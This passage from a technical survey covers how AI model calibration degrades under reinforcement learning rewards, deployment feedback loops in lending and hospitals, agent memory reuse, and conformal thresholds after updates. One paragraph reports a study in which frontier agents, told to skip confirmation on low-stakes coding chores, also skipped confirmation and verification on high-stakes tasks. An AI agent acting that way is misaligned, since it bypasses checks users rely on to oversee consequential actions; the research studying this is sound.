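| Added Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 on the kind of question it trained on, although Damani and colleagues conclude that it hurts calibration. The model was badly overconfident before training, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. ECE got worse only on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. In both cases, ECE after training was almost exactly equal to the error rate, which suggests that the model was stating close to 100% confidence for nearly every answer. An AUROC of 0.50 is consistent with this and means that no temperature could have corrected the stated confidences.

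The Brier term reduced ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. On mathematics, it gave an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward. Most of the benefit came from the reward itself. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier term still had an ECE of 0.09 without that reasoning. A separate confidence model did nearly as well on familiar questions and leaves the original model unchanged, but it requires running a second large model. On unfamiliar datasets, an ECE of 0.21 is still high.

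Later work supports the main result in other models. Tan and colleagues found that a right-or-wrong reward produced the most overconfidence of the eight main schemes they compared, and that the Brier version was well calibrated. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to thresholds. Suppose a system should act only when its confidence is above t. It can be scored 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so that answering has a positive expected score only if p, the probability of being right, is above t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer scores −9. Averaging these scores over many thresholds produces a reward for stated confidence. The Brier version weights each threshold by 2(1 − t), so a threshold of 0.1 gets nine times as much weight as one of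 0.9, although automatic systems usually act at high thresholds.

Equal weights give a reward of c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one, which punishes confident mistakes much more. This version was also well calibrated on one mathematics dataset, though it tended to be cautious. But on a harder dataset, its accuracy on the easiest problems was 33%, compared with 53% under a right-or-wrong reward. A developer who needs reliable confidence near a high threshold may have to accept some risk of lower accuracy, or fit the confidence separately after training.

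All of these rewards need an outside judgment of whether the answer is correct. If a majority vote decided correctness instead, the same formula would train the model to state the probability that its answer agrees with the majority. As training on votes pushed agreement towards 100%, the stated confidence that maximizes the reward would also rise, even for wrong answers.

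## When a system's actions decide what data it sees

True outcomes can correct mistakes that a model's own votes would reinforce, but a deployed system often influences which outcomes it sees. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only after granting the loan. A hospital that treats a patient because of a warning never finds out what would have happened without the treatment. A model that retrains on such incomplete records can lose its calibration even if every label is accurate.

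### Covariate shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs X that leaves P(Y | X), the distribution of the outcome Y for a given input, unchanged (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024, *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*).

Suppose a classifier reads road signs in photographs taken by day and by night, and gives every answer the same confidence.

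| Photographs | Accuracy | Share of old inputs | Share of new inputs | New share / old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Night | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

On the old mix, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88, so a developer who fits the confidence to held-out images from that period sets it to 0.88. On the new mix, accuracy is 0.74, so the classifier is overconfident by 14 percentage points, although it classifies each kind of photograph as accurately as before. If its confidence had been 0.95 for daytime photographs and 0.60 for nighttime ones, it would have been calibrated on both mixes. Covariate shift can make confidence miscalibrated when it is right only on average over easy and hard inputs.

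In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration for neural networks, using increasingly distorted images. Calibration worsened with distortion, and a temperature fitted on undistorted images preserved it less well than averaging the predictions of several networks. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) tested a thyroid cancer model on patients from a different place. AUROC was still close to 0.90, but the model predicted about 163 cases for every 100 that occurred. The calibration slope, which compares true log-odds with predicted ones and should be 1, was 0.304. Correcting the predictions would take a temperature of about 3.3 and a shift in the baseline risk. Hospitals can differ in more than their mix of patients, so covariate shift may not explain the whole error.

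Importance weighting corrects for a new mix by counting each old example in proportion to how common its kind has become:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

In a calibration set of 1,000 old photographs, the classifier gets 760 of 800 day images and 120 of 200 night images right. Weighting the day images by 0.5 and the night images by 3 gives the accuracy on the new mix, (0.5 × 760 + 3 × 120) / 1,000 = 0.74, without any new labels.

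The method becomes unreliable where old data are scarce. If only 10 of the 1,000 old photographs were taken at night, each would need a weight of 60, and one lucky guess among them would raise the estimated accuracy by 6 percentage points. A common measure of the loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 500 in the original example and about 28 in this one. With no night photographs, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The developer also has to know or estimate both input distributions, which is difficult for images or text unless the system itself chose the inputs and logged how it chose them.

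### Outcomes seen only for the cases acted on

Selection can bias a lending model in a way that importance weighting can't correct. Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical in a lender's records. Half have steady work and repay 90% of the time, while the other half repay 50% of the time. A loan officer asks about work at the interview, doesn't write the answer down, and lends only to people with steady work. The repayment rate in the records is then 90%, and a model trained on them predicts a 90% chance of repayment for all 1,000 applicants. If the lender replaces the officer with the model and approves everyone, only 70% will repay.

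The model would have looked perfectly calibrated in any test on the lender's past loans. The officer's choice changed the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcomes, so this isn't covariate shift. If the officer had used only recorded information, the outcomes of approved applicants would still be a fair guide to others with the same records. But the lender would have no examples of the types of applicant it always refuses, so the model's confidence about them would be a guess based on other types.

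The lender can fill the gap by approving a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, so that each of these loans represents 50 applicants. With 10,000 such applicants, this yields 200 outcomes, enough to estimate a repayment rate near 50% with a standard error of about 3.5 points, but around 100 of the loans would go bad. A code editor could do the same with much less harm. Cursor's Tab model gets no feedback on suggestions it withholds, and showing a few of them at random would reveal whether its estimates below the cut-off are right.

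### Actions that change the outcome

In medicine, the purpose of a warning is usually to prevent what it predicts. If patients with certain signs have a risk r of deteriorating without treatment, and acting on the warning averts a share e of those cases, the records will show a rate of

r × (1 − e)

With r = 0.8 and e = 0.5, a retrained model learns a risk of 0.4. Suppose the hospital gives extra treatment only when the predicted risk is above 0.5. The new model no longer triggers an alert, so the extra treatment stops and the risk returns to 0.8, twice the model's prediction. Retraining again would restore the alerts and restart the cycle.

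If the hospital acted on any risk above 0.3, the alerts would continue and 0.4 would remain an accurate forecast for patients who receive the treatment, but a poor guide to who needs it. Whether the score is calibrated depends on whether it is meant to describe risk under current care or risk without intervention. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) call a model's influence on the outcomes it predicts performativity, and note that researchers agree much less on what to measure when monitoring such a model than when validating it. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, trace the miscalibration to the old score, which affects outcomes through the interventions it prompts.

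The most detailed simulation is by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*. They divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a mortality model on one period, and simulated its use in the next. They changed some of the recorded deaths it correctly predicted to survivals, as if doctors had acted in time. They then retrained and recalibrated the model and repeated the process.

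Even when only 5% of correct warnings averted a death, one retraining reduced AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly rated as safe, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Calibration got worse, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as the formula predicts. Recalibrating at every step didn't prevent this, presumably because the recalibration labels had the same fault. In the published version, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

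These losses seem large for such a low rate of averted deaths. The simulation also turned 1% of correctly predicted survivals into deaths, to represent neglect of patients whom the model had rated as safe. Survivors far outnumber patients who die, so this could explain much of the loss. In a second scenario, where a kidney-injury model averted some later deaths, a new mortality model overestimated risk instead, although averted deaths alone should have made it underestimate risk.

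Colacci and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, found a smaller effect for a model in use. CHARTwatch has predicted which patients will deteriorate on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. The researchers used surveys and chart reviews of 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often alerts prevented deterioration, then simulated retraining across a range of values for that rate. The simulation closest to the hospital's experience assumed that 10% of alerts were effective. Each retraining changed AUROC by less than 2%, though the losses added up over time.

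Colacci and colleagues suggest removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert may have saved them. This may protect the ranking but could badly distort the probabilities. If 100 patients have an alert and 30 deteriorate, removing the other 70 leaves only patients who deteriorated. A model trained mainly on such records would learn a risk close to 100% for such patients, and AUROC might not reveal the error. Vaid and colleagues also tried recording whether staff had acted on each prediction and giving the model that information. Their mitigations mostly restored precision-recall performance but not specificity.

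A wrong warning can also bring about the outcome it predicts. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an intensive-care model that wrongly rates a patient as terminally ill. Doctors switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies early, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. If a group of patients has a natural death risk of 0.6 and this happens to everyone in the group who would have lived, the recorded death rate becomes 1. The retrained model's predicted risk for the group then rises towards 1, and later records match it.

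Adam and colleagues simulated this with about 31,000 hospital records, updating a mortality model every year up to 2019 and testing it on the following year's patients. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm entered the training data as a death. The alert threshold with the best initial F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, had a false positive rate of 19%, but a threshold with a 9% rate led to a better model on average after 2002. Correcting a random half of the false alarms worked better than raising the threshold enough to halve them, because a higher threshold removes only the borderline ones.

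Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, where it runs but staff don't see its predictions. Such a trial can't detect this problem because unseen predictions don't change outcomes. An earlier paper by the same team, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), found that AUROC was also a misleading measure of the loop and that the false positive rate was more reliable. Updating the model on each new batch made it more vulnerable than refitting it on all the data. This is a concern for continually learning systems because they usually update in small batches.

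### Clinical models drift without retraining too

A clinical model can lose calibration even when nobody updates it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites work by Davis and colleagues in which models of kidney injury in hospital patients increasingly overestimated risk over the years, while their discrimination remained stable. *Validation is not enough* (2026) reports that calibration also degraded earlier and further than discrimination in several deployed systems, and that AUROC stayed acceptable for long periods. The drift was more closely associated with changes in how hospitals recorded data, such as more missing values and longer delays, than with changes in the patients. An importance weight based on age or diagnosis would miss this kind of drift.

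Drift can also affect decisions beyond the individual patient. In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, Ravi Parikh described drift in a risk score that the US veterans' health system uses. Among high-risk veterans receiving palliative care, the false positive rate rose from 61% to 69%. The health system also uses the score to decide which patients count towards a national quality measure, so the drift distorts that measure.

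Retraining helps when the new outcomes are trustworthy. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) replayed several years of children's emergency visits, including major disruptions. Weekly retraining gave an ECE of 0.031 and a Brier score of 0.113, compared with 0.052 and 0.123 for a model that never changed. The simulation used past records, so the model's predictions had no influence on who was admitted. If a hospital used the predictions to decide on admissions, they would affect the outcomes used for retraining, and the gain from weekly retraining might shrink or reverse.

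### Choosing the highest estimate

A system that compares several actions and takes the one with the highest estimate will tend to overestimate its choice, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose ten actions are each truly worth 0.5, and the system estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected value of the highest estimate is

0.5 + 0.1 × 1.54 ≈ 0.65

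where 1.54 is the average maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. With 100 actions, the winning estimate averages 0.75. The system would look calibrated over all its estimates and overconfident about everything it actually did.

The standard correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average. If true values vary around a mean μ with standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the best guess for an action is

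μ + s² / (s² + σ²) × (estimate − μ)

When s and σ are equal, the correction halves an estimate's distance from the mean, so with μ = 0.5 an estimate of 0.65 becomes 0.575. In the example with ten equal actions, s is zero and every estimate shrinks to 0.5. The correction requires reasonable values for s and σ, and a model that underestimates its own errors will shrink its estimates too little.

True outcomes can also correct the overestimates. Suppose the system keeps taking the action with the highest estimate until the outcomes bring that estimate down to 0.5, then moves to the next overestimated action, and continues until no estimate is above 0.5. On average, five of the ten actions started too high, and feedback has corrected all of them. The other five started too low, by 0.08 on average. The system has never tried them, so their estimates remain at about 0.42.

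Learning from real feedback has therefore left this system calibrated about the actions it takes and underconfident about the ones it avoids. This does no harm when all actions are equally good. But if one of the rejected actions were worth 0.6 and had an initial estimate of 0.45, the system would never try it and so never correct the estimate. Noisy outcomes make the problem worse, because a good action's estimate may also fall below the others after bad early results, and the system would then never try it again.

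The correction works less well when the system rarely repeats a choice. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose a new one with a higher predicted fitness. The search can lead to regions where predictions are "desirable but untrustworthy". A laboratory test corrects the prediction for that protein, but the next search covers new proteins with new errors, and again favours the overestimated ones.

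Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift, because the training data determine which inputs the model receives next while the true relation between sequence and fitness stays the same. Prinster and colleagues extend the idea to many rounds, where the shifts can accumulate. In both settings the designer controls how the system picks its inputs, so it is possible to calculate importance weights. Both papers use these weights to adapt conformal prediction.

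### Agents that reuse their own records

An agent with fixed weights can create similar loops through its memory. It stores what it did on past tasks, retrieves the most similar records when a new task arrives, and uses them as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the stored solution is right, but when it is wrong, the agent repeats the mistake and may store it as a further example.

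They compared four policies for adding records, using agents that query health records, plan a car's path and classify network attacks. The table shows the success rate in per cent.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every attempt | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Attempts a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
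| Attempts that match the true answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

An agent that stored everything did worse than one that learned nothing. To confirm that stored mistakes were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced its own solutions with correct ones. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on a language model's approval to decide what to store.

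Deleting records that had led to poor results helped only when the judge was reliable. On the network-attack task, deletion raised the success rate from 63.33% to 67.67% when the judge used true answers, but lowered it from 60.67% to 53.08% when the judge was a language model. These experiments did not measure confidence. But if an operator measured confidence by agreement among repeated samples, retrieving a mistake could raise that confidence, because all the samples would tend to follow the same example.

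Agents often also store general rules or summaries, which can outlast the evidence behind them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared storing raw attempts with storing inferred rules, over ten rounds with three models and three benchmarks. The rules did worse in seven of nine settings. The paper also directly compared discarding the guidance an agent wrote for each task with keeping it for later. Discarding it raised Llama-4-Scout's success on household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 92.7% to 96.0%.

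Wang and colleagues suggest that a faulty rule shapes an agent's later attempts, and that the agent then infers the same rule again from those attempts, even if someone has deleted the original. The evidence for this step is weaker. In most settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect themselves, but hard tasks could produce the same pattern. In a separate test on 30 tasks, deliberately wrong rules lowered success only from 23% to 20%, or by about one task. Their own agent uses past outcomes to choose how to turn its records into guidance, and adds a bonus for methods it has seldom tried. The bonus is a standard defence against the lasting underestimates described above.

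Storage can also raise the confidence of a claim without any new evidence. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two commercial memory products that condense conversations into facts and found that the products rewrote tentative remarks as flat statements. If a person's role later changed in a conversation the agent never saw, the memory kept the old role without marking it as outdated, and the agent usually acted on it. Agents gave much less weight to most hedged notes, so keeping the original wording would help. In Kwon's tests, a second, reliable source also restored correct decisions.

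Repeated rewriting has a similar effect. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that qualifications drift as an agent repeatedly consolidates its memory. More thorough checking can push confidence too low, so it isn't a simple cure. When the researchers asked a model to verify four additional true statements, its confidence in an unchanged memory often fell. The share of valid memories accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6% for Gemma, but only from 99.4% to 98.1% for Qwen.

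A note that an agent saves to memory can be accurate and still do harm on a different kind of task, just as confidence estimates fitted to daytime data can fail at night. *The Memory Trap* (Liang and Fernández Fisac, 2026) tested six frontier models, including recent Claude models and GPT-5.6. After users asked them to skip confirmation on low-stakes coding chores, the agents also skipped confirmation and verification in simulated high-stakes tasks. Sometimes the agent had written the note too broadly, and sometimes it misapplied the note.

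Few studies have directly measured how memory affects calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites an observation from a survey by Oh and colleagues that an agent's stated confidence becomes more inflated as its stored context grows. The best experimental evidence suggests that memory can instead improve calibration when it is designed to. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stored each past task with the model's stated confidence and whether it had succeeded. For a new task, their method finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates the share that succeeded. The model then reads retrieved cases and restates its confidence, which the method averages with that success rate.

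On AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating everyday apps, this reduced average ECE across four models from 0.26 to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.86. Most of the benefit remained when a separate language model, which agreed with the true result 91% of the time, judged the outcomes. When the model graded its own attempts, the memory did worse than a memory that recorded no outcomes, because the grades were wrong on the confident mistakes it was supposed to catch.

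The records in such a memory also depend on the agent that produced them. Using another model's records lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets, and Zhang and colleagues expect an improving agent's old records to become less useful in the same way. If an agent declined tasks when its confidence was low, its memory would also lack outcomes for those tasks.

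## How an update invalidates thresholds fitted on the old model

A confidence threshold, like an agent's stored records, goes out of date when the model behind it changes. The effect is easiest to measure in conformal prediction, because a conformal threshold has a stated success rate that anyone with labelled examples can check.

### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It needs a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled examples that played no part in the training. For a classifier, the procedure is:

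1. Give each calibration example a score, equal to one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted error rate. This score is the threshold q.
3. For each new input, output every answer whose score is at most q, which means every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 200 calibration examples and a 90% target, the position is 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, so the threshold is the 181st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, each prediction set contains every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.15. The set may contain one answer for an easy question and several for a hard one.

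The true answer to a new question also has a score, which is still unknown. The method assumes that this score and the 200 calibration scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 201 scores is equally likely. The new score is then among the lowest 181 with probability 181/201, or 90.05%, and whenever it is, the set contains the true answer. This coverage guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are uncalibrated, although a poor model produces large sets.

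The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 200 examples, the real coverage varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. A very small calibration set can't support a strict target. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) had only 82 calibration examples for one programming benchmark. A 99% target would have required the 83rd smallest score, so no finite threshold was valid.

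Independent draws from one distribution give exchangeable scores as long as the same model scores all of them. After an update, the 200 calibration scores come from the old model and the new score comes from the updated model, so the guarantee no longer holds, even if the questions haven't changed.

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and an update has the same effect as halving the temperature. Answers that had probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 now have 0.94 and 0.06. Accuracy is unchanged, but the old threshold now excludes the second answer, along with every other answer whose old probability was between 0.15 and about 0.30. If the true answer was in that range for 8% of questions, coverage falls from 90% to 82%. Rescoring the 200 examples with the new model would move the threshold from 0.85 to about 0.97 and restore the old sets exactly. If the update instead had the effect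 of doubling the temperature, the old threshold would admit answers whose old probability was as low as 0.03, so coverage would rise above 90% and the sets would grow.

### Changing only the settings

Even a change in how an operator runs a model can have this effect. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the trained models and test questions the same and varied only the temperature and the quantization (the numerical precision of the stored weights). They tested eight models of up to about 7 billion parameters under 12 combinations of settings.

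The models ran on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit weights. Thresholds fitted under the same settings gave an average coverage of 0.902. Thresholds fitted under the other 11 combinations of settings gave 0.639 on average, and the worst combination for each model gave 0.508. Nine of those 11 used a higher temperature, so most of the thresholds were fitted on softer probabilities, as in the halved-temperature example.

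The effect of mismatched thresholds varied a great deal between datasets. On a set of phone commands, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. On a topic-classification dataset, average coverage was 0.795 for one model and 0.946 for another, so a mismatch can also produce too much coverage. Using the largest of the 12 thresholds restored coverage in nearly every case but made the prediction sets larger. An operator can use this method for settings that can be tried in advance, but not for a future update, because its weights don't exist yet.

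### Coverage loss in sequential fine-tuning

In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five open models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on eight sequences of tasks. One sequence rotated through six language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, and another moved from general questions to legal ones. Each task had 10,000 labelled training examples. During training, they tested the updated models with the old 90% thresholds.

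Shihab and colleagues left one sequence out of their main averages because it involved writing code, which doesn't fit the conformal guarantee. Across the other seven, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. They report an average ratio of coverage loss to accuracy loss of 3.4, although dividing those two averages gives 3.8. In the most lopsided case, Llama-3 8B on the GLUE tasks, coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. The 8-billion-parameter Llama lost more coverage than the 1-billion-parameter one on every sequence. Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models produce sharper probabilities, so a small change in the weights moves the scores further.

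Methods that protect accuracy protected coverage much less. On a sequence that mixed several kinds of task, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy by 8.3 points and its coverage by 33.1 points. Experience replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training, reduced the accuracy loss to 1.7 points but the coverage loss only to 22.8. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, left an accuracy loss of 4.1 points and a coverage loss of 28.5. None of the ten methods tested brought the coverage loss below 22 points. This makes sense because accuracy requires only that the right answer has the highest probability, while coverage depends on how high that probability is.

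The detailed results for one run of Pythia-1.4B are less clear-cut. The table lists the GLUE tasks in training order and gives coverage at the thresholds fitted before any fine-tuning.

| Task | Accuracy before | Coverage before | After SST-2 | After CoLA | After MNLI | After all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| MRPC | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
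| CoLA | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| MNLI | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| RTE | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The largest drop in coverage, 53 points, from 87% to 34%, was on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It came after the model had trained only on SST-2, a set of film reviews sorted by sentiment. At that stage the model's accuracy on MNLI was 0.30, no better than the 0.33 or so expected from guessing among three answers. A model that is guessing can reach 87% coverage only if most of its sets contain all three answers, whereas sets with a single guess would reach about 34%. The update therefore probably replaced sets of all three answers with single confident guesses, although Shihab and colleagues don't report the set sizes needed to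 confirm this.

That is still dangerous for a system that asks a person whenever the prediction set is large. The headline figures wrongly suggest that a competent model lost its calibration. On SST-2, the only task the model did well from the start, coverage stayed between 0.89 and 0.91 after five of the six updates.

Coverage also rose in many cells of the table. After all six updates, it averaged 0.93 across the tasks, up from 0.90 at the start. This is hard to reconcile with the summary results, which show a loss of 15 points for the same model and sequence, averaged over three random seeds, with a typical spread between seeds of only 1 to 3 points. The finding that old thresholds become unreliable is well supported, including by Doula and Mühlhäuser's experiments, but the ratio of 3.4 is less reliable.

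The training examples had true labels, so wrong pseudo-labels can't explain the drift, and updating the weights was enough to cause it. It is less certain whether learning from a model's own answers also damages calibration before it damages accuracy, since the five-round self-training experiment described earlier was mostly inconclusive on that point.

### Model drift and data drift

A live system may face new inputs as well as new weights. Let C(model, data) be the coverage of the old threshold when a given model scores a given set of data. The total loss then splits into two parts:

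C(old, old) − C(new, new) = [C(old, old) − C(new, old)] + [C(new, old) − C(new, new)]

Model drift is the change in coverage caused by the update, and data drift is the change caused by new inputs. Suppose coverage is 0.90 for the old model on old data, 0.78 for the new model on old data, and 0.72 for the new model on new data. The update then lowered coverage by 12 points, and the change in inputs lowered it by another 6. An operator can measure model drift by running the new model on the saved calibration set, but measuring data drift requires labels for recent inputs.

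Shihab and colleagues give an upper limit for each part. Data drift can't exceed the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. Model drift can't exceed M × L × d, where d is the distance between the old and new weights, L is the most a score can change per unit of that distance, and M is the highest density of old scores near the threshold. Density matters because an example changes from covered to uncovered only if its score crosses the threshold. Nobody knows L for a large network, so the formula is more useful for explaining the loss than for predicting it.

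In the GLUE experiment, each task's test data stayed the same, so all of the coverage loss came from model drift. Shihab and colleagues tried to predict the change in coverage for each task after each update of Pythia-1.4B. The change in accuracy explained only 18% of the variance, while the shift in the scores explained 89%. They measured that shift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores.

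The 89% is partly arithmetic, because the change in coverage is the gap between those same two distributions at the threshold, which cannot exceed their largest gap. The 18% is more useful, because it means an operator who watches accuracy learns little about coverage. Both figures come from one model on one sequence. Measuring the shift in scores also requires true answers, so it saves no labelling over measuring coverage directly.

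### Calibration replay

Shihab and colleagues' remedy, calibration replay, refits the thresholds after every update:

1. When a new task arrives, set aside m labelled examples of it, such as 200, and never train on them.
2. After each update, run the new model on the stored examples of every task so far.
3. For each task, sort the new scores and take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as that task's threshold.
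4. Use this threshold for new inputs from the same task.

The new model now produces both the stored scores and the score of the next input, so they are exchangeable again and the 90% guarantee holds again, however much the weights have changed. The stored examples also must not be used to choose between candidate updates, because a model selected for its results on them would look better than it is.

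The table shows the average coverage loss for Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence.

| Recalibration after each update | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| None (old thresholds) | 33.1 |
| One threshold, fitted on the latest task only | 12.8 |
| A new temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, fitted on all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| A new threshold for each task, 200 examples | 1.8 |
| A new threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

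The remaining 1.8 points are probably sampling noise. With 200 examples, coverage from a correctly fitted threshold misses 90% by about 1.7 points on average, in either direction. The coverage loss also shrank as the stored sets grew, from 4.8 points with 50 examples per task to 0.6 with 1,000. Fitting a new temperature helped much less, presumably because a temperature is chosen to reduce the average loss over all examples, while coverage depends on the examples near the threshold.

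Pooling fails because it guarantees 90% coverage only for the mixture of tasks. If two tasks are equally common, one threshold might cover 98% of the true answers on the easy task and 82% on the hard one. With eight equally common tasks, all the permitted errors could in principle fall on one task, reducing its coverage to 20%. An operator who checked only the pooled figure would miss this, because it would still be 90%.

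Shihab and colleagues' set-up doesn't support their claim that calibration replay takes less than 1% of the memory of experience replay. They store 200 examples for each of eight tasks, or 1,600 in total, while 1% of their training data would be only 800 examples. Either amount is trivial to store, and the main burden is labeling held-out examples for every task.

*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) may offer a way to use fewer new labels. The method learns from unlabelled pairs how to map one kind of input to another, then uses that mapping to transfer the labelled calibration examples. After a model update, an operator could easily produce such pairs by running the same inputs through both versions. But the paper tested the method on corrupted images and different types of remote-sensing data, and an updated model may behave differently.

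### When nobody knows the task

Per-task thresholds also require the system to identify which task an input belongs to. This is a problem in class-incremental learning, where new classes keep arriving and one classifier must choose among all of them. *DATS* (2025) found that the best temperature varied between past tasks and was lower for the most recent ones, so a single temperature couldn't calibrate them all. It estimates how close each input is to the tasks the model has learned and adjusts the temperature accordingly. *MT-CC* (2026) also uses a separate temperature for each group.

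Developers often keep a few old training examples but no held-out ones. A temperature fitted directly on training examples would be too low, because the model has already learned to answer them confidently. *T-CIL* (Hwang, Kim and Whang, 2025) therefore fits the temperature on stored images that have been altered to make them harder. It alters images from old tasks more strongly, because accuracy on those tasks is usually lower.

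In *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (2024), Li, Piccoli and colleagues tested a pooled predecessor of calibration replay on photographs in 100 classes that arrived ten at a time. For a network trained with experience replay, ECE was 38.4% without correction and 23.7% with a temperature fitted on the latest classes. Adding stored held-out examples from earlier classes to the fitting data reduced it to 14.6%.

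But accuracy fell from 40.4% to 15.3%. The temperature could affect accuracy because Li and colleagues left it in the network while the network trained on the next classes. With the same stored examples, rescaling each class's logit separately gave an ECE of 26.0% and an accuracy of 46.8%. A developer can avoid the problem by applying the temperature only to the finished model's outputs and removing it before the next round of training.

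Language models that keep learning new subjects face both kinds of drift. In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one subject after another, then tested them on open-ended questions without giving the system each question's subject. Their method samples several answers to each question, groups similar answers, and keeps the groups that are common enough. With Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, coverage was above the target when easy geography questions dominated the test and below it when harder entertainment questions did.

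Their correction estimates the mix of subjects without labels. A text encoder assigns each question to the nearest subject, and the calibration set shows how often it makes each kind of mistake. Suppose the encoder labels 90% of geography questions and 20% of entertainment questions as geography. If it labels 55% of the test questions as geography, the true share g satisfies 0.9g + 0.2(1 − g) = 0.55, so g is 0.5. The method uses the estimated shares as importance weights for the calibration examples. The estimates were within 11% of the true counts, and coverage moved close to the target.

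This weighting corrects data drift but not model drift. Zhou and Cheng had to generate new answers to the calibration questions after each round of training, because answers from an earlier version are not exchangeable with those of the current one. They could reuse the questions and the true answers, which are the expensive part. A correct answer that never appears among the samples can't enter the set at any threshold, so if an update makes the model forget a subject, recalibration may be unable to restore the earlier coverage.

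### Thresholds on other scores

An update can also break thresholds that have no conformal guarantee, as most deployed thresholds do not. Security companies often retrain their detectors to keep up with new attacks, while their customers set their own thresholds for blocking or raising an alert. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco that converts each new model's raw scores to a fixed scale. On that scale, a threshold of 0.5 always flags one harmless input in 1,000, so customers can keep their settings after an update.

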